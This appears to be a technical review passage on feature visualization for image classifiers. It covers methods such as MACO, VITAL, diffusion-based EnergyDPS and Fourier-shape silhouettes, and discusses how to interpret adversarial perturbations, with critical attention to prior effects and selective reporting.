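Measuring the difference in an early layer works better than measuring it in pixels or in a late layer. Take one image that is grey at brightness 100, another at 102, and a third with stripes that alternate between the two. The root-mean-square difference per pixel is 2 between the plain images and 1.4 between the stripes and either of them. A penalty on pixel differences is therefore small for faint stripes, and the search covers the background with them. The early layers of a network contain edge detectors, which respond to the stripes but not to plain grey, so a penalty there discourages faint patterns. A penalty in a late layer allows new objects to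 appear, because many different images produce similar activations there.

The photograph changes beyond recognition if λ is too small and shows no visible change if λ is too large. *Feature Accentuation* finds the useful range by measuring how far the image moves in the early layer at extremely small and large values of λ, then choosing a value that gives a distance in between. Across 50 photographs, the range differed much more between two networks than between images, so one search per network and layer is often enough.

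Its usual settings are 100 steps with 16 random crops per step, ranging in size from 5% to 99% of the image. Small crops sharpen the detail, but using only small crops fills the picture with tiny objects. The learning rate also matters, because a rate that works from noise can move the image far from the photograph in the first few steps, and the image may never return to it.

The most natural use is to explain a network's mistakes. A network labelled a barber shop as a truck, and strengthening the "truck" logit made a wrinkled curtain look like the side of a truck. In another photograph, arrows with orange tips and grey shafts became a chainsaw. These explanations are plausible and specific enough to test, for instance by recolouring the arrows, but *Feature Accentuation* doesn't report such a test. They are also selected examples.

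A visible change doesn't show that the feature was present in the original image. When *Feature Accentuation* strengthened "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the animal changed dramatically, even though the original photograph strongly suppressed that logit. A perfect example of a feature might hardly change, because there is little left to strengthen. To address this, the paper proposes a mask that shows the changes only where an attribution map, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the response, has high values.

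If each heatmap is scaled from its own lowest value to its own highest, an image of an iguana will always have some region that looks important for "school bus". *Feature Accentuation* instead compares each value with those from a large set of photographs. It hides the changes where the value falls below a chosen percentile and shows them fully where the value is above a higher one, so an image can be masked completely. The result still depends on the percentiles and the quality of the heatmap.

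### Making the images differ

A single run, from noise or a photograph, shows one way to excite the target. *Feature Visualization* looks for others by optimizing several images together and adding a diversity term that rewards them for being different. The version in the article compares textures. For each image it computes a table G, with one entry for each pair of channels i and j:

G[i, j] = Σ A[x, y, i] A[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y.

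An entry is large when both channels are active in the same places. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images, so it increases as the tables become less alike.

The sum runs over all positions, so moving an object doesn't make an image count as different. Suppose a layer has an eye channel and a fur channel, and each image has two positions. If both channels are active on the left in one image and on the right in another, the images' tables are identical and their similarity is 1. If a third image has the eye on the left and the fur on the right, its similarity to the other two is 0.71, so the term rewards new combinations of features at the same position.

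The dog-fur images were made this way, with channel 143 in layer 4a of GoogLeNet as the target. One image had suggested a dog's head, but only the fur appeared in all of them. Because the images were optimized to differ, whatever they still shared is a good candidate for what is needed to activate the channel. Eyes might still raise the response, and comparing the activations of images with and without them would test this.

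The differences between the images are less reliable than what they share. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to differ can add unrelated things, such as eyes, or divide a category unnaturally. Another channel responded to many kinds of ball, but its images blended them instead of showing a football in one and a tennis ball in another. Methods that start from varied photographs, or from clusters of activations recorded on them, can separate such cases more naturally.

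### Restarts and selection

A simpler way to get varied pictures is to repeat the search from different random noise. Yosinski and colleagues used such runs to judge what doesn't affect a unit. If the pictures differ in some respect but all excite the unit, its response probably doesn't depend on that respect. However, the runs can all reach similar peaks, so similarities among their pictures are weaker evidence than similarities that remain under a diversity term.

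The TRIBE v2 study ran five restarts for each of seven brain regions. All five images for the face region had some facial features, although their arrangement varied. The highest-scoring image was not clearly the most face-like. It produced a response of 0.339, more than four times the 0.080 for the single photograph of a face that the study tried. When scores are this far above the response to a real face, a higher score need not mean a better likeness.

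The study's main figure also involves some selection. According to its caption, one of the five face images is a replacement, the clearest face the method had ever produced. Readers can't tell how many attempts it came from, so it provides little evidence of how often the method produces faces. The other four images still support the claim that the method tends to produce them. Rerunning the search may not resolve the question either, because small differences in the graphics card's arithmetic made runs with the same random seed diverge.

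Suppose a target has nothing to do with faces, but 10% of runs happen to produce something a hopeful viewer would call a face. A single run will mislead that viewer 10% of the time, the best of five runs 41%, and the best of twenty 88%. Readers can't tell from the published picture how many runs there were. A hand-picked image can show that a target sometimes produces a pattern, but without the number of attempts it can't show that the pattern is typical.

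Choosing settings by eye is less of a problem if the same settings apply to every target. Yosinski and colleagues reviewed images from 300 random combinations of settings and kept four of the combinations. This favours images that people can interpret, but not a particular interpretation of one unit. But they also chose the four most interpretable images for most of the classes they displayed, which weakens their claim that viewers could nearly always guess the class.

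Picking the image with the highest response avoids wishful thinking but favours extreme images. It is better to fix the settings and the number of restarts in advance and publish every result. If there is room for only one image, it is fair to use the run with the median response or let someone who doesn't know the target choose. Yosinski and colleagues partly did this by publishing, alongside their hand-picked examples, one image for every filter in their network's five convolutional layers, all made with the same settings, so readers can compare the two sets.

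## Constraining the image so that people can read it

Random shifts and weighted waves discourage noise but don't prevent it. Tighter constraints usually weaken the response, because an image that must resemble a photograph can't use every pattern that activates the target. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They made images for class logits with a new method, MACO, and then removed its parts one after another. FID measures how much a set of images differs from real photographs in a separate network's features, so a lower FID means more natural images.

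| Method | Logit reached | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| MACO without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| MACO without random crops or added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier recipe from *Feature Visualization* | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier recipe without random changes | 12.4 | 312.5 |

(The two reduced versions of MACO also lack a mask that hides unimportant regions, but the mask hardly affected either number.)

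Loosening the constraints in either method raised the logit and made the images less natural. But the full Fourier recipe produced a lower logit and less natural images than full MACO, so some constraints lower the logit more than they need to. Response strength was a poor guide to readability in the TRIBE v2 study, and *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was.

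### Why the basic recipe fails on large networks

The weights in the Fourier recipe make high-frequency waves grow slowly, but they don't limit how large those waves can become. If the gradient keeps pushing a high-frequency wave in the same direction, it can still become much stronger than in any photograph.

This seems to happen in large networks. Fel and colleagues used the recipe to make ten images for each of the 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer, and the images had far more energy in the fast waves than ImageNet photographs do. They didn't see this in the older networks LeNet and VGG, and adding more random transformations didn't fix it. They suspect that the weights stop working when a network is very deep, but they don't show why.

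The images can fail even on the network that produced them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) applied the recipe to ResNet50, which gave the intended label to only 21% of the resulting images. For ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer, the figure was 17%. This is surprising because the search was raising that label's logit. One possible explanation is that the same patterns also raise other logits, which a logit target does not prevent.

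### Fixing the strength of every wave

A wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)),

where φ lists the phases, r lists the magnitudes, and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. The magnitudes are averages over ImageNet photographs, so one calculation serves for every target.

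Changing only the phases can alter a picture a great deal. A row of four pixels with values 1, 0, 0, 0 has a single bright spot, and a row with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 has a single dark one. A Fourier transform gives both rows the same four magnitudes, 1, 1, 1, 1, so MACO could turn one into the other. It could not produce the alternating pattern 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, whose magnitudes are 0, 0, 2, 0, with only the fastest wave present. Fixing the magnitudes therefore blocks strong fine patterns but still lets the search move edges. Fel and colleagues kept the phases free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

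At each of 256 steps, MACO builds the image, adds a little random noise, takes random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average, and adjusts the phases to raise the target. It also averages the pixel gradients over the run and uses the resulting map as a transparency mask, which hides the regions that the search hardly changed.

The comparison used 500 class images for each of three networks. MACO's FID was slightly better than the Fourier recipe's on all three: 231 against 250 on FlexiViT, 242 against 258 on another vision transformer, and 313 against 318 on a ResNet. The difference was larger when six other classifiers labelled the images. They gave the intended label to 48–97% of MACO's images, depending on the pair of networks, and to 20–64% of the Fourier images. Patterns that exploit one network's quirks should transfer poorly to others, so the labelling results are better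 evidence than FID that MACO's images contain features the classifiers share.

MACO uses the same fixed magnitudes for every target, so its image for a unit that detects fine mesh has no more fine detail than its image for one that detects sky. Fel and colleagues accept that showing what a network relies on may sometimes require an image with an unnatural spectrum. MACO also keeps high-frequency waves at their normal strength, and the search could presumably still arrange them into a faint adversarial pattern.

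### Adding up several resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build the image from a stack of smaller ones:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r)), summed over resolutions r from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224.

Each P_r is an image r pixels wide, which "resize" enlarges to 224 pixels. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts every P_r together.

The earlier two-pixel image shows why this favours large shapes. Its gradient was 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. If we add a component that changes both pixels by the same amount, and leave out the tanh for simplicity, the component's gradient is 3 − 1 = 2. A step of size 1 then changes the first pixel by 3 + 2 = 5 and the second by −1 + 2 = 1, so both get brighter. In a full image, a coarse component adds up the gradients of thousands of pixels, and the contributions from a checkerboard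 mostly cancel.

This makes the method another kind of preconditioning. Like the Fourier weights, and unlike MACO, it slows down fine patterns without limiting them. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why it works so well.

The method optimizes an image to match a caption, as measured by CLIP. It runs for 100 steps with three CLIP models, using 32 copies of the image per step, each with random noise and a shift of up to 56 pixels. The main evidence for the stack is a comparison of three pictures. Optimizing pixels directly gave noise, adding the random changes and the extra models gave some structure, and adding the stack gave a coherent image. The strength of the waves in a finished image also falls with frequency roughly as it does in photographs. The paper reports no benchmark scores or comparisons with MACO, and some CLIP models produced bad images for no obvious reason.

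For one set of pictures, the target rewarded similarity to "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" as well as to the caption, and penalized similarity to "Optical Character Recognition". The penalty was there because CLIP otherwise tended to produce images with the requested words written in them. Removing the writing helps if the goal is an attractive picture, but it also hides a finding about CLIP, since the writing suggests that written words can stand in for the object.

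### Matching photographs inside the network

VITAL replaces activation maximization with a search for an image whose activations at each layer have about the same distribution as those of real photographs. The reference set for a class is 50 random photographs from that class, and the reference set for an internal unit is the patches of photographs that excite the unit most.

VITAL sorts each channel's activations by size before comparing them. For example, a channel might have four positions, with values of 3, 0, 5 and 1 in the generated image, while the sorted values in the photographs average 0, 0, 1 and 7. VITAL matches the two sets in order of size, so the position with the largest value in the generated image gets the largest photograph value as its target. The targets are therefore 1, 0, 7 and 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, (4 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.25, and the search changes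 the pixels to reduce it. An image covered in copies of the same eye would have high values at all four positions, and the loss would push three of them down.

Görgün and colleagues tested class images on five networks. These results are for ResNet50 and include DeepInversion, an older method that raises the logit while matching simpler statistics. CLIP was not used to make the images, so it provides a more independent check than ResNet50.

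| Images | ResNet50 gives intended label | CLIP gives intended label | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly | | 69.1% | |

For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's images more often than photographs, 68.2% against 64.8%. VITAL's images are unlikely to be more realistic than photographs, so the difference is probably because they are more typical of their class. In a study, 58 people described images without being told the class. Their descriptions were closer to the correct label for VITAL's images than for those from MACO or DeepInversion, by more than 0.2 in median text similarity.

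MACO scored much lower in this rival paper than in its original tests, where other classifiers recognized 82–97% of the images made for a ResNet. Here, ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the images made for ResNet50 itself, and 2% when they were 1,024 pixels wide. The two studies used different versions of ResNet, different image sizes and different optimizers, so the lower scores may be due as much to the settings as to MACO itself.

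For 90 internal units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. A VITAL image excited the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs about 56% of the time, compared with 31% for a Fourier image and 26% for a MACO image. So with these settings, Fourier and MACO, the two methods that explicitly maximize activation, usually excited the unit less than its best photographs.

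VITAL copies typical activations, so its images can include things that merely accompany the target. For example, a bird's beak often appears near grass, so channels that respond to grass will be active in the reference patches. For internal units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target. When Görgün and colleagues tried this on the class "agaric", a mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and its colouring remained. They describe a trade-off in which people recognize the whole mushroom more easily, but the cap may be closer to what the network uses.

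Sorting also discards the position of each activation. This may be why VITAL has trouble with objects with complex arrangements of parts, such as ambulances, and why one of its images of a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure.

### Searching inside a generative model

A generative model is a network that produces pictures, and one trained on photographs can act as a very strong natural-image prior. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. They searched for the code y that maximizes

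f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where f is the target's activation in the network under study. The gradient runs back through that network to the pixels and then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay frozen, and limits taken from real photographs keep each number in the code within a normal range.

The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. Its images for CaffeNet looked almost real, and it also worked well on a network of similar design trained to recognize places. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and even worse for ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these networks differ too much from CaffeNet, or that their depth weakens the gradient. They compared methods by eye and did not score readability because they thought no rigorous measure existed.

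Newer methods use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over the words of a prompt. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, a diffusion model generates a picture from it, and the classifier scores the picture. The gradient then passes back through all three models to a set of adjustable numbers that influence the language model's choice of words. The result is a picture with a readable prompt, which might reveal, for example, that the classifier relies on the background to recognize a class.

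DiffExplainer optimizes prompt vectors that needn't correspond to words. In a comparison with DEXTER, a hundred people judged both methods' pictures against heatmaps of what the classifier attends to in photographs. They preferred DEXTER for meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour.

Words may be too coarse for features inside a network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tried DEXTER on a sparse autoencoder feature of DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

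### From one best image to a distribution

The same paper, from May 2026, proposes a general account of what a feature visualization should be. It replaces the single best image with a probability distribution q over images, from which one can draw many samples. The distribution should stay as close as possible to p, the distribution of natural images, while its average activation reaches a chosen level m:

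minimize KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), subject to Σ q(x)s(x) ≥ m.

Here s(x) is the feature's activation on image x. The KL divergence is zero when q and p are identical, and it grows as q gives more weight to images that are rare under p. To solve the problem, add a multiplier β for the activation condition and another for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) + constant, so

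q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)).

Every image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. A larger m requires a larger β.

Suppose there are only four kinds of image, and the feature responds weakly to tennis courts, more strongly to tennis balls, and most strongly to a certain kind of static. The table compares this solution with a cutoff that keeps every image with an activation of at least 2.

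| Image | Natural probability p | Activation s | Cutoff at 2 | β = 1.05 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landscape | 90% | 0 | 0% | 30.8% | 0.2% |
| Tennis court | 8% | 2 | 80% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| Tennis ball | 2% | 4 | 20% | 45.6% | 10.8% |
| Static | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 88.2% |
| Average activation | 0.24 | | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| KL divergence from p | 0 | | 2.30 | 1.44 | 12.2 |

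For the tennis court at β = 1.05, the product is 0.08 × exp(1.05 × 2) = 0.653. The four products add up to 2.923, so the tennis court's share is 0.653/2.923 = 22.3%.

Plain activation maximization would always return static. Picking the four strongest from 1,000 photographs would almost certainly return four balls and miss the courts. The β = 1.05 solution has the same average activation as the cutoff but is closer to natural images. *A Distributional View* proves that, at equal average activation, the exponential solution is never further from p than a cutoff is.

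The example also shows two weaknesses. Only the average activation has to reach the target, so 31% of the samples are landscapes that don't activate the feature at all, and a grid of four samples would contain at least one landscape 77% of the time. And when the required activation is too high, static dominates the images despite the prior. Readers therefore need to see several images at more than one value of β. For a real DINOv3 feature, the paper's samples showed court-like surfaces and lines at low activations and a clear tennis ball at high ones.

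Nobody can list all natural images, so the paper uses a diffusion model in place of p. Its method, EnergyDPS, changes the denoising process:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. At each step, use the diffusion model to estimate the finished image.
3. Compute the feature's activation on that estimate, and its gradient with respect to the current noisy image.
4. Take the usual denoising step, then move the image a little along the gradient, in proportion to β.

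This only approximates the ideal distribution, because an exact method would need a correction at each noise level, and nobody knows how to compute that correction efficiently.

On 100 features, at similar activations, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for a baseline labelled MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second quality measure, it almost tied with DiffExplainer, 6.78 to 6.75. Without knowing which method was used, four people also rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their averages were 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for the MACO baseline and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. The paper's summary gives 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, which match the averages of only the first three raters. The raters differed widely, and one gave the MACO baseline an average of 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90.

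The paper's comparison may not have tested MACO, which fixes the magnitudes and changes only the phases. The appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes optimizing pixels directly. If the experiments used that method, we can learn little about MACO from the results.

### Leaving only the outline

Another way to make an image readable is to restrict it to a single cue. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, optimize a silhouette on a black background, with no texture or colour. The outline is a closed curve,

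z(t) = Σ c(k) exp(ikt), summed over k from −K to K,

where t runs once around the curve and each complex number z(t) gives a horizontal and a vertical position. A small K allows only smooth outlines, and a large K allows fine wiggles. To fill in the shape, the method computes how many times the curve winds around each pixel, which is zero for pixels outside it. This calculation is differentiable, so the gradient of a class score can reach the coefficients c(k). With K = 25 there are only 51 of them.

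For "tench", K = 10 was enough to produce a recognizable fish. "Golden retriever" needed K = 25, and the shape was more abstract even though ResNet-50 gave that label a probability of 81.5%. For "ice bear", the probability rose from 1% at K = 5 to 99% at K = 25. With K above 20, the search across all 1,000 ImageNet classes succeeded more than 96% of the time on most of the seven networks tested, and about 90% of the time on a Swin Transformer.

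The tench is good evidence that a fish-shaped outline is enough for that label, but a successful silhouette doesn't show that the network relies on outlines when texture is also available. The overall success rate is harder to interpret, because ImageNet includes many classes without a distinctive outline. A search that succeeds on nearly all of them may partly be finding wiggles that work like adversarial perturbations. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used these shapes as masks over photographs and noticed thin tails extending into the background. They suspect that the tails carry class information of their own, and recommend K = 6 for masks.

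### Does the constraint supply the meaning?

People want these images to show what a unit has learned to use. For example, Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to use grass.

But their generator had learned from photographs, so it might draw grass around any mower. The main objection to strong priors is that the viewer can't separate the network's contribution from the generator's, and Fel and colleagues avoid them for this reason. They also left such methods out of their benchmark, since a prior that forces images to look natural will score well on naturalness whatever the network has learned.

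An experiment in *A Distributional View* suggests that the problem can be serious. It generated images for one DINOv3 feature while pulling them, with increasing strength, towards a caption about a great white shark. The content of the images changed drastically, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can therefore activate this feature about equally, and which one is generated depends on something other than the feature, normally the prior but in this experiment the caption.

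The paper also replaced its diffusion model with one trained only on faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 but was still higher than either rival's. Such a model is poorly suited to picturing most features, so a high QualiCLIP score can't show that the content came from the network.

VITAL has no generator, but its reference photographs raise the same concern. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other things to the 50 from the right class, CLIP recognized 47% of the resulting images, down from 67%. ResNet50 still gave the intended label to 99.9% of them, so its predictions didn't show that the reference set had contaminated the images.

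Some evidence supports the use of priors. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the overall structure of their images comes from the network under study. When they kept the same generator but changed the network and the target, they got scenes instead of objects, so the prior can't have determined everything. For units in the scene network, the images also largely agreed with an independent method that finds the regions that matter by covering parts of real photographs. Both results suggest that the main subject of an image usually comes from the target. They are weaker evidence about accompanying details such as the grass, because a generator would add details of that kind.

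A second objection applies even without a learned prior. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research group's website, points out that there are two searches. The program adjusts pixels to excite a unit, and the researchers adjust the program, keeping the changes that make its images easier to understand. If the researchers continue until the images are intelligible, that intelligibility can't confirm that the unit has an intelligible role. Nguyen and colleagues openly chose the settings that produced the best-looking pictures. The fine patterns that researchers try to remove may also matter when the network processes real photographs, and nobody had shown otherwise when the group wrote its critique.

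The group still considers the images useful as exploratory research, which can suggest what a unit does, and expects a well-tuned image to show the most intelligible part of a unit's role. *A Distributional View* instead argues that natural images are a reasonable reference because people can inspect them and the network learned from them. It concedes that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses, and that any result depends on the chosen prior.

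I'd put most weight on how much a constraint could have supplied.

MACO takes only the average strength of each wave from photographs, and these averages don't depict mowers or lawns. Grass in a MACO image of a mower would therefore be better evidence about the network than grass in an image from a generator trained on thousands of pictures of gardens.

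## Making small adversarial perturbations and interpreting them

An adversarial perturbation needs no generator or reference photographs, and the limit on its size can't add content of its own, such as grass in a picture of a mower. The pattern therefore comes entirely from the network and the photograph. It is hard to interpret because people usually see only noise in it.

### One step with the sign of the gradient

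The quickest method takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the training cost J, reduce each entry to its sign, and move every pixel value by the same amount ε:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇J(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. Entries of 0.002 and 5 both become +1. If the budget limits the change to each value separately, this is the most damaging small step, because a value that moves by less than ε leaves part of its allowance unused. To push the image towards a chosen label t instead, compute the cost for t and subtract the step.

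A weighted sum shows how such small changes add up. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour image 224 pixels wide, and the average size of a weight is 0.01. Moving each value by 4/255 (four brightness steps) in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by

150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 24.

If the output is the difference between two logits, this multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 18 billion. Changes with random signs have a far smaller effect, because most of them cancel. The table assumes that every weight has a size of 0.01.

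| Image | Values | Shift with computed signs | Typical shift with random signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 23.6 | 0.06 |

The computed shift grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. This also explains why training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of up to ε per pixel, and the sign method still caused errors on 86–90% of test digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

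The result depends on the size of the weights as well as their number. If the weights' average size were 0.0001, the same edit to the photograph would shift the output by only 0.24.

### Repeated steps within a budget

A real network is only roughly a weighted sum, so its gradient changes as the image moves, and several small steps usually do more damage than one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient steps, which repeat

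x ← Π(x + α sign(∇J(x, y))),

where α is the step size and Π brings the image back within the budget. For a limit on each value, Π just clips. If a pixel starts at 100 with a limit of 8, five upward steps of 2 would take it to 110, so Π holds it at 108.

If the budget instead limits the total length of the change, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. Π then shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it exceeds that limit. Converting between the two kinds of budget helps avoid confusing them. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

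| Image | Budget | Equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 colour | 8/255 per value | Total length of at most 1.74 |
| 32 × 32 colour | Total length 0.5 | 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly |
| 32 × 32 colour | Total length 2.5 | 11.5/255 per value if spread evenly |
| 224 × 224 colour | 4/255 per value | Total length of at most 6.1 |

The size of the change that a given ε represents also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007, which equals one brightness step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the same ε would be nearly two steps.

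In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used a typical recipe of ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Mądry and colleagues start each search at a random point within the limit, so that repeated runs explore different directions.

For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starts. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the perturbations were almost perpendicular to one another and about as far apart as random points within the budget. A few restarts are therefore enough to estimate how vulnerable a network is on a given image. But one perturbation is a poor guide to what the network relies on, because another run would probably produce a very different pattern that works about equally well.

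### Why the pattern looks like noise

Taking the sign of the gradient removes much of the information a person could interpret. It changes an unimportant patch of sky as much as an animal's eye, so the perturbation has no blank background. The gradient also contains checkerboards and other fine patterns caused by strides and pooling, and the perturbation budget does not require neighbouring pixels to change together.

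These can't be the only reasons, because Goodfellow and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier with no hidden layers, which told handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the pixels. The worst perturbation was the sign of each weight, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A person couldn't recognize this perturbation as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. So a noisy perturbation doesn't show that a network has learned something strange, since even a weighted sum of pixels can produce one.

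### Averaging over many networks

A perturbation can also contain a readable pattern that is too weak to see. Suppose perturbations computed on different networks each consist of a shared part of length 0.2 and an unrelated part of length 0.98. Any two are about 88 degrees apart, which is almost perpendicular. But averaging 2,700 of them leaves the shared part at 0.2 and shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.02.

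In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. When the perturbations were meant only to cause a wrong answer, their average often looked like the original object with its light and dark areas reversed. Adding this average to the photograph reduces the contrast of the parts that the networks use.

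Participants saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast increased, and chose from 20 labels. Excluding the best and worst participant in each group of twelve, they picked the original object's label 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Nobody tested people on perturbations from a single network, but VGG-16, an image classifier that was not one of the 270 networks, labeled 5.5% of the single-network perturbations correctly and 56% of the averaged ones.

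The averaged patterns were also better at fooling networks. With a change of 0.02 per pixel value, perturbations from one network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. Averaging therefore produces a nicer picture without discarding the part that fools networks.

Menn and colleagues then kept only the part of each averaged perturbation that covered the object, which reduced accuracy to 32–37%. Keeping only the background part left accuracy at 61–69%, even though the background was larger. This shows that changes to the object matter more, but it doesn't show that their readable shape is the reason. Scrambling the pattern inside the object's outline would be a useful control.

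When the search targeted a particular label, the average could show features of that label. A hen pushed toward "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat pushed toward "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes. This worked best for similar classes. When the classes are dissimilar, there are many ways to make the change, such as making a car look more like a snake, so different networks' changes tended to cancel.

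An averaged perturbation is evidence about what many networks have in common. A quirk of the one network under study would mostly disappear.

### Accumulating over many photographs

To study a single network, one can average over photographs instead. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, looked for one perturbation that would make a network give the same chosen label to many different images. Such a pattern can't depend much on the details of any one photograph. Their method has five main steps:

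1. Choose a starting photograph and 256 others at random, leaving out the target class.
2. Apply the current perturbation to the starting photograph and 31 of the others.
3. Combine their gradients for the target label, giving the starting photograph half the weight.
4. Move the perturbation along a running average of these gradients, or in the opposite direction if that gives the label a higher probability.
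5. Shrink the perturbation if its length exceeds 10, and repeat until the label's average probability reaches 80%.

A refinement stage then passes the perturbation itself through the network's convolutional layers. It multiplies the perturbation by five where the layers' average activation is high and sets the rest to zero. The search runs for 300 iterations in total, with a refinement after every 50.

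The patterns for VGG-16 contained shapes people could connect with the target label, such as nails and centipedes. Other networks also produced recognizable patterns, and different starting photographs produced different versions. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are better aligned with human perception than single-image perturbations suggest.

The evidence for this is mostly a set of selected pictures, with no test of whether people can identify them without the labels. The refinement also favours concentrated shapes, because it repeatedly strengthens whatever already activates the network. The result is therefore closer to activation maximization than to an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A fair test would compare pictures made with and without refinement.

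### Training on the wrong labels

Visible shapes explain only part of what perturbations contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many perturbations change patterns that really do predict the label, even if people can't see them. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they treat a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if

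E[y f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robust if the average stays above zero after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

E[min y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Suppose a shape feature has an average of 0.5, which a perturbation within the budget can lower by 0.1, while a texture feature has an average of 0.6, which such a perturbation can lower by 1. The worst-case averages are 0.4 and −0.4, so only the shape feature is robust. Ordinary training does not discourage using the texture feature, which predicts the label slightly better.

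To test whether networks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Give each training photograph a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as calling every dog a cat.
3. Perturb the photograph slightly so that the network gives it the new label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed photographs with their new labels.
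5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

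Guessing would score about 10% on either. The fixed rule gives the most convincing result because visible features point to the wrong answer. If the new network had learned what dogs look like, it would have classified dogs in the test set as cats. It could score well only by learning from the perturbations.

With random labels, some accuracy might come from faint robust features that the perturbation adds. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found a small effect of this kind. Assigning labels by a fixed rule controls for this effect.

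The comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. It could still be copying features, which is what they claimed it was doing.

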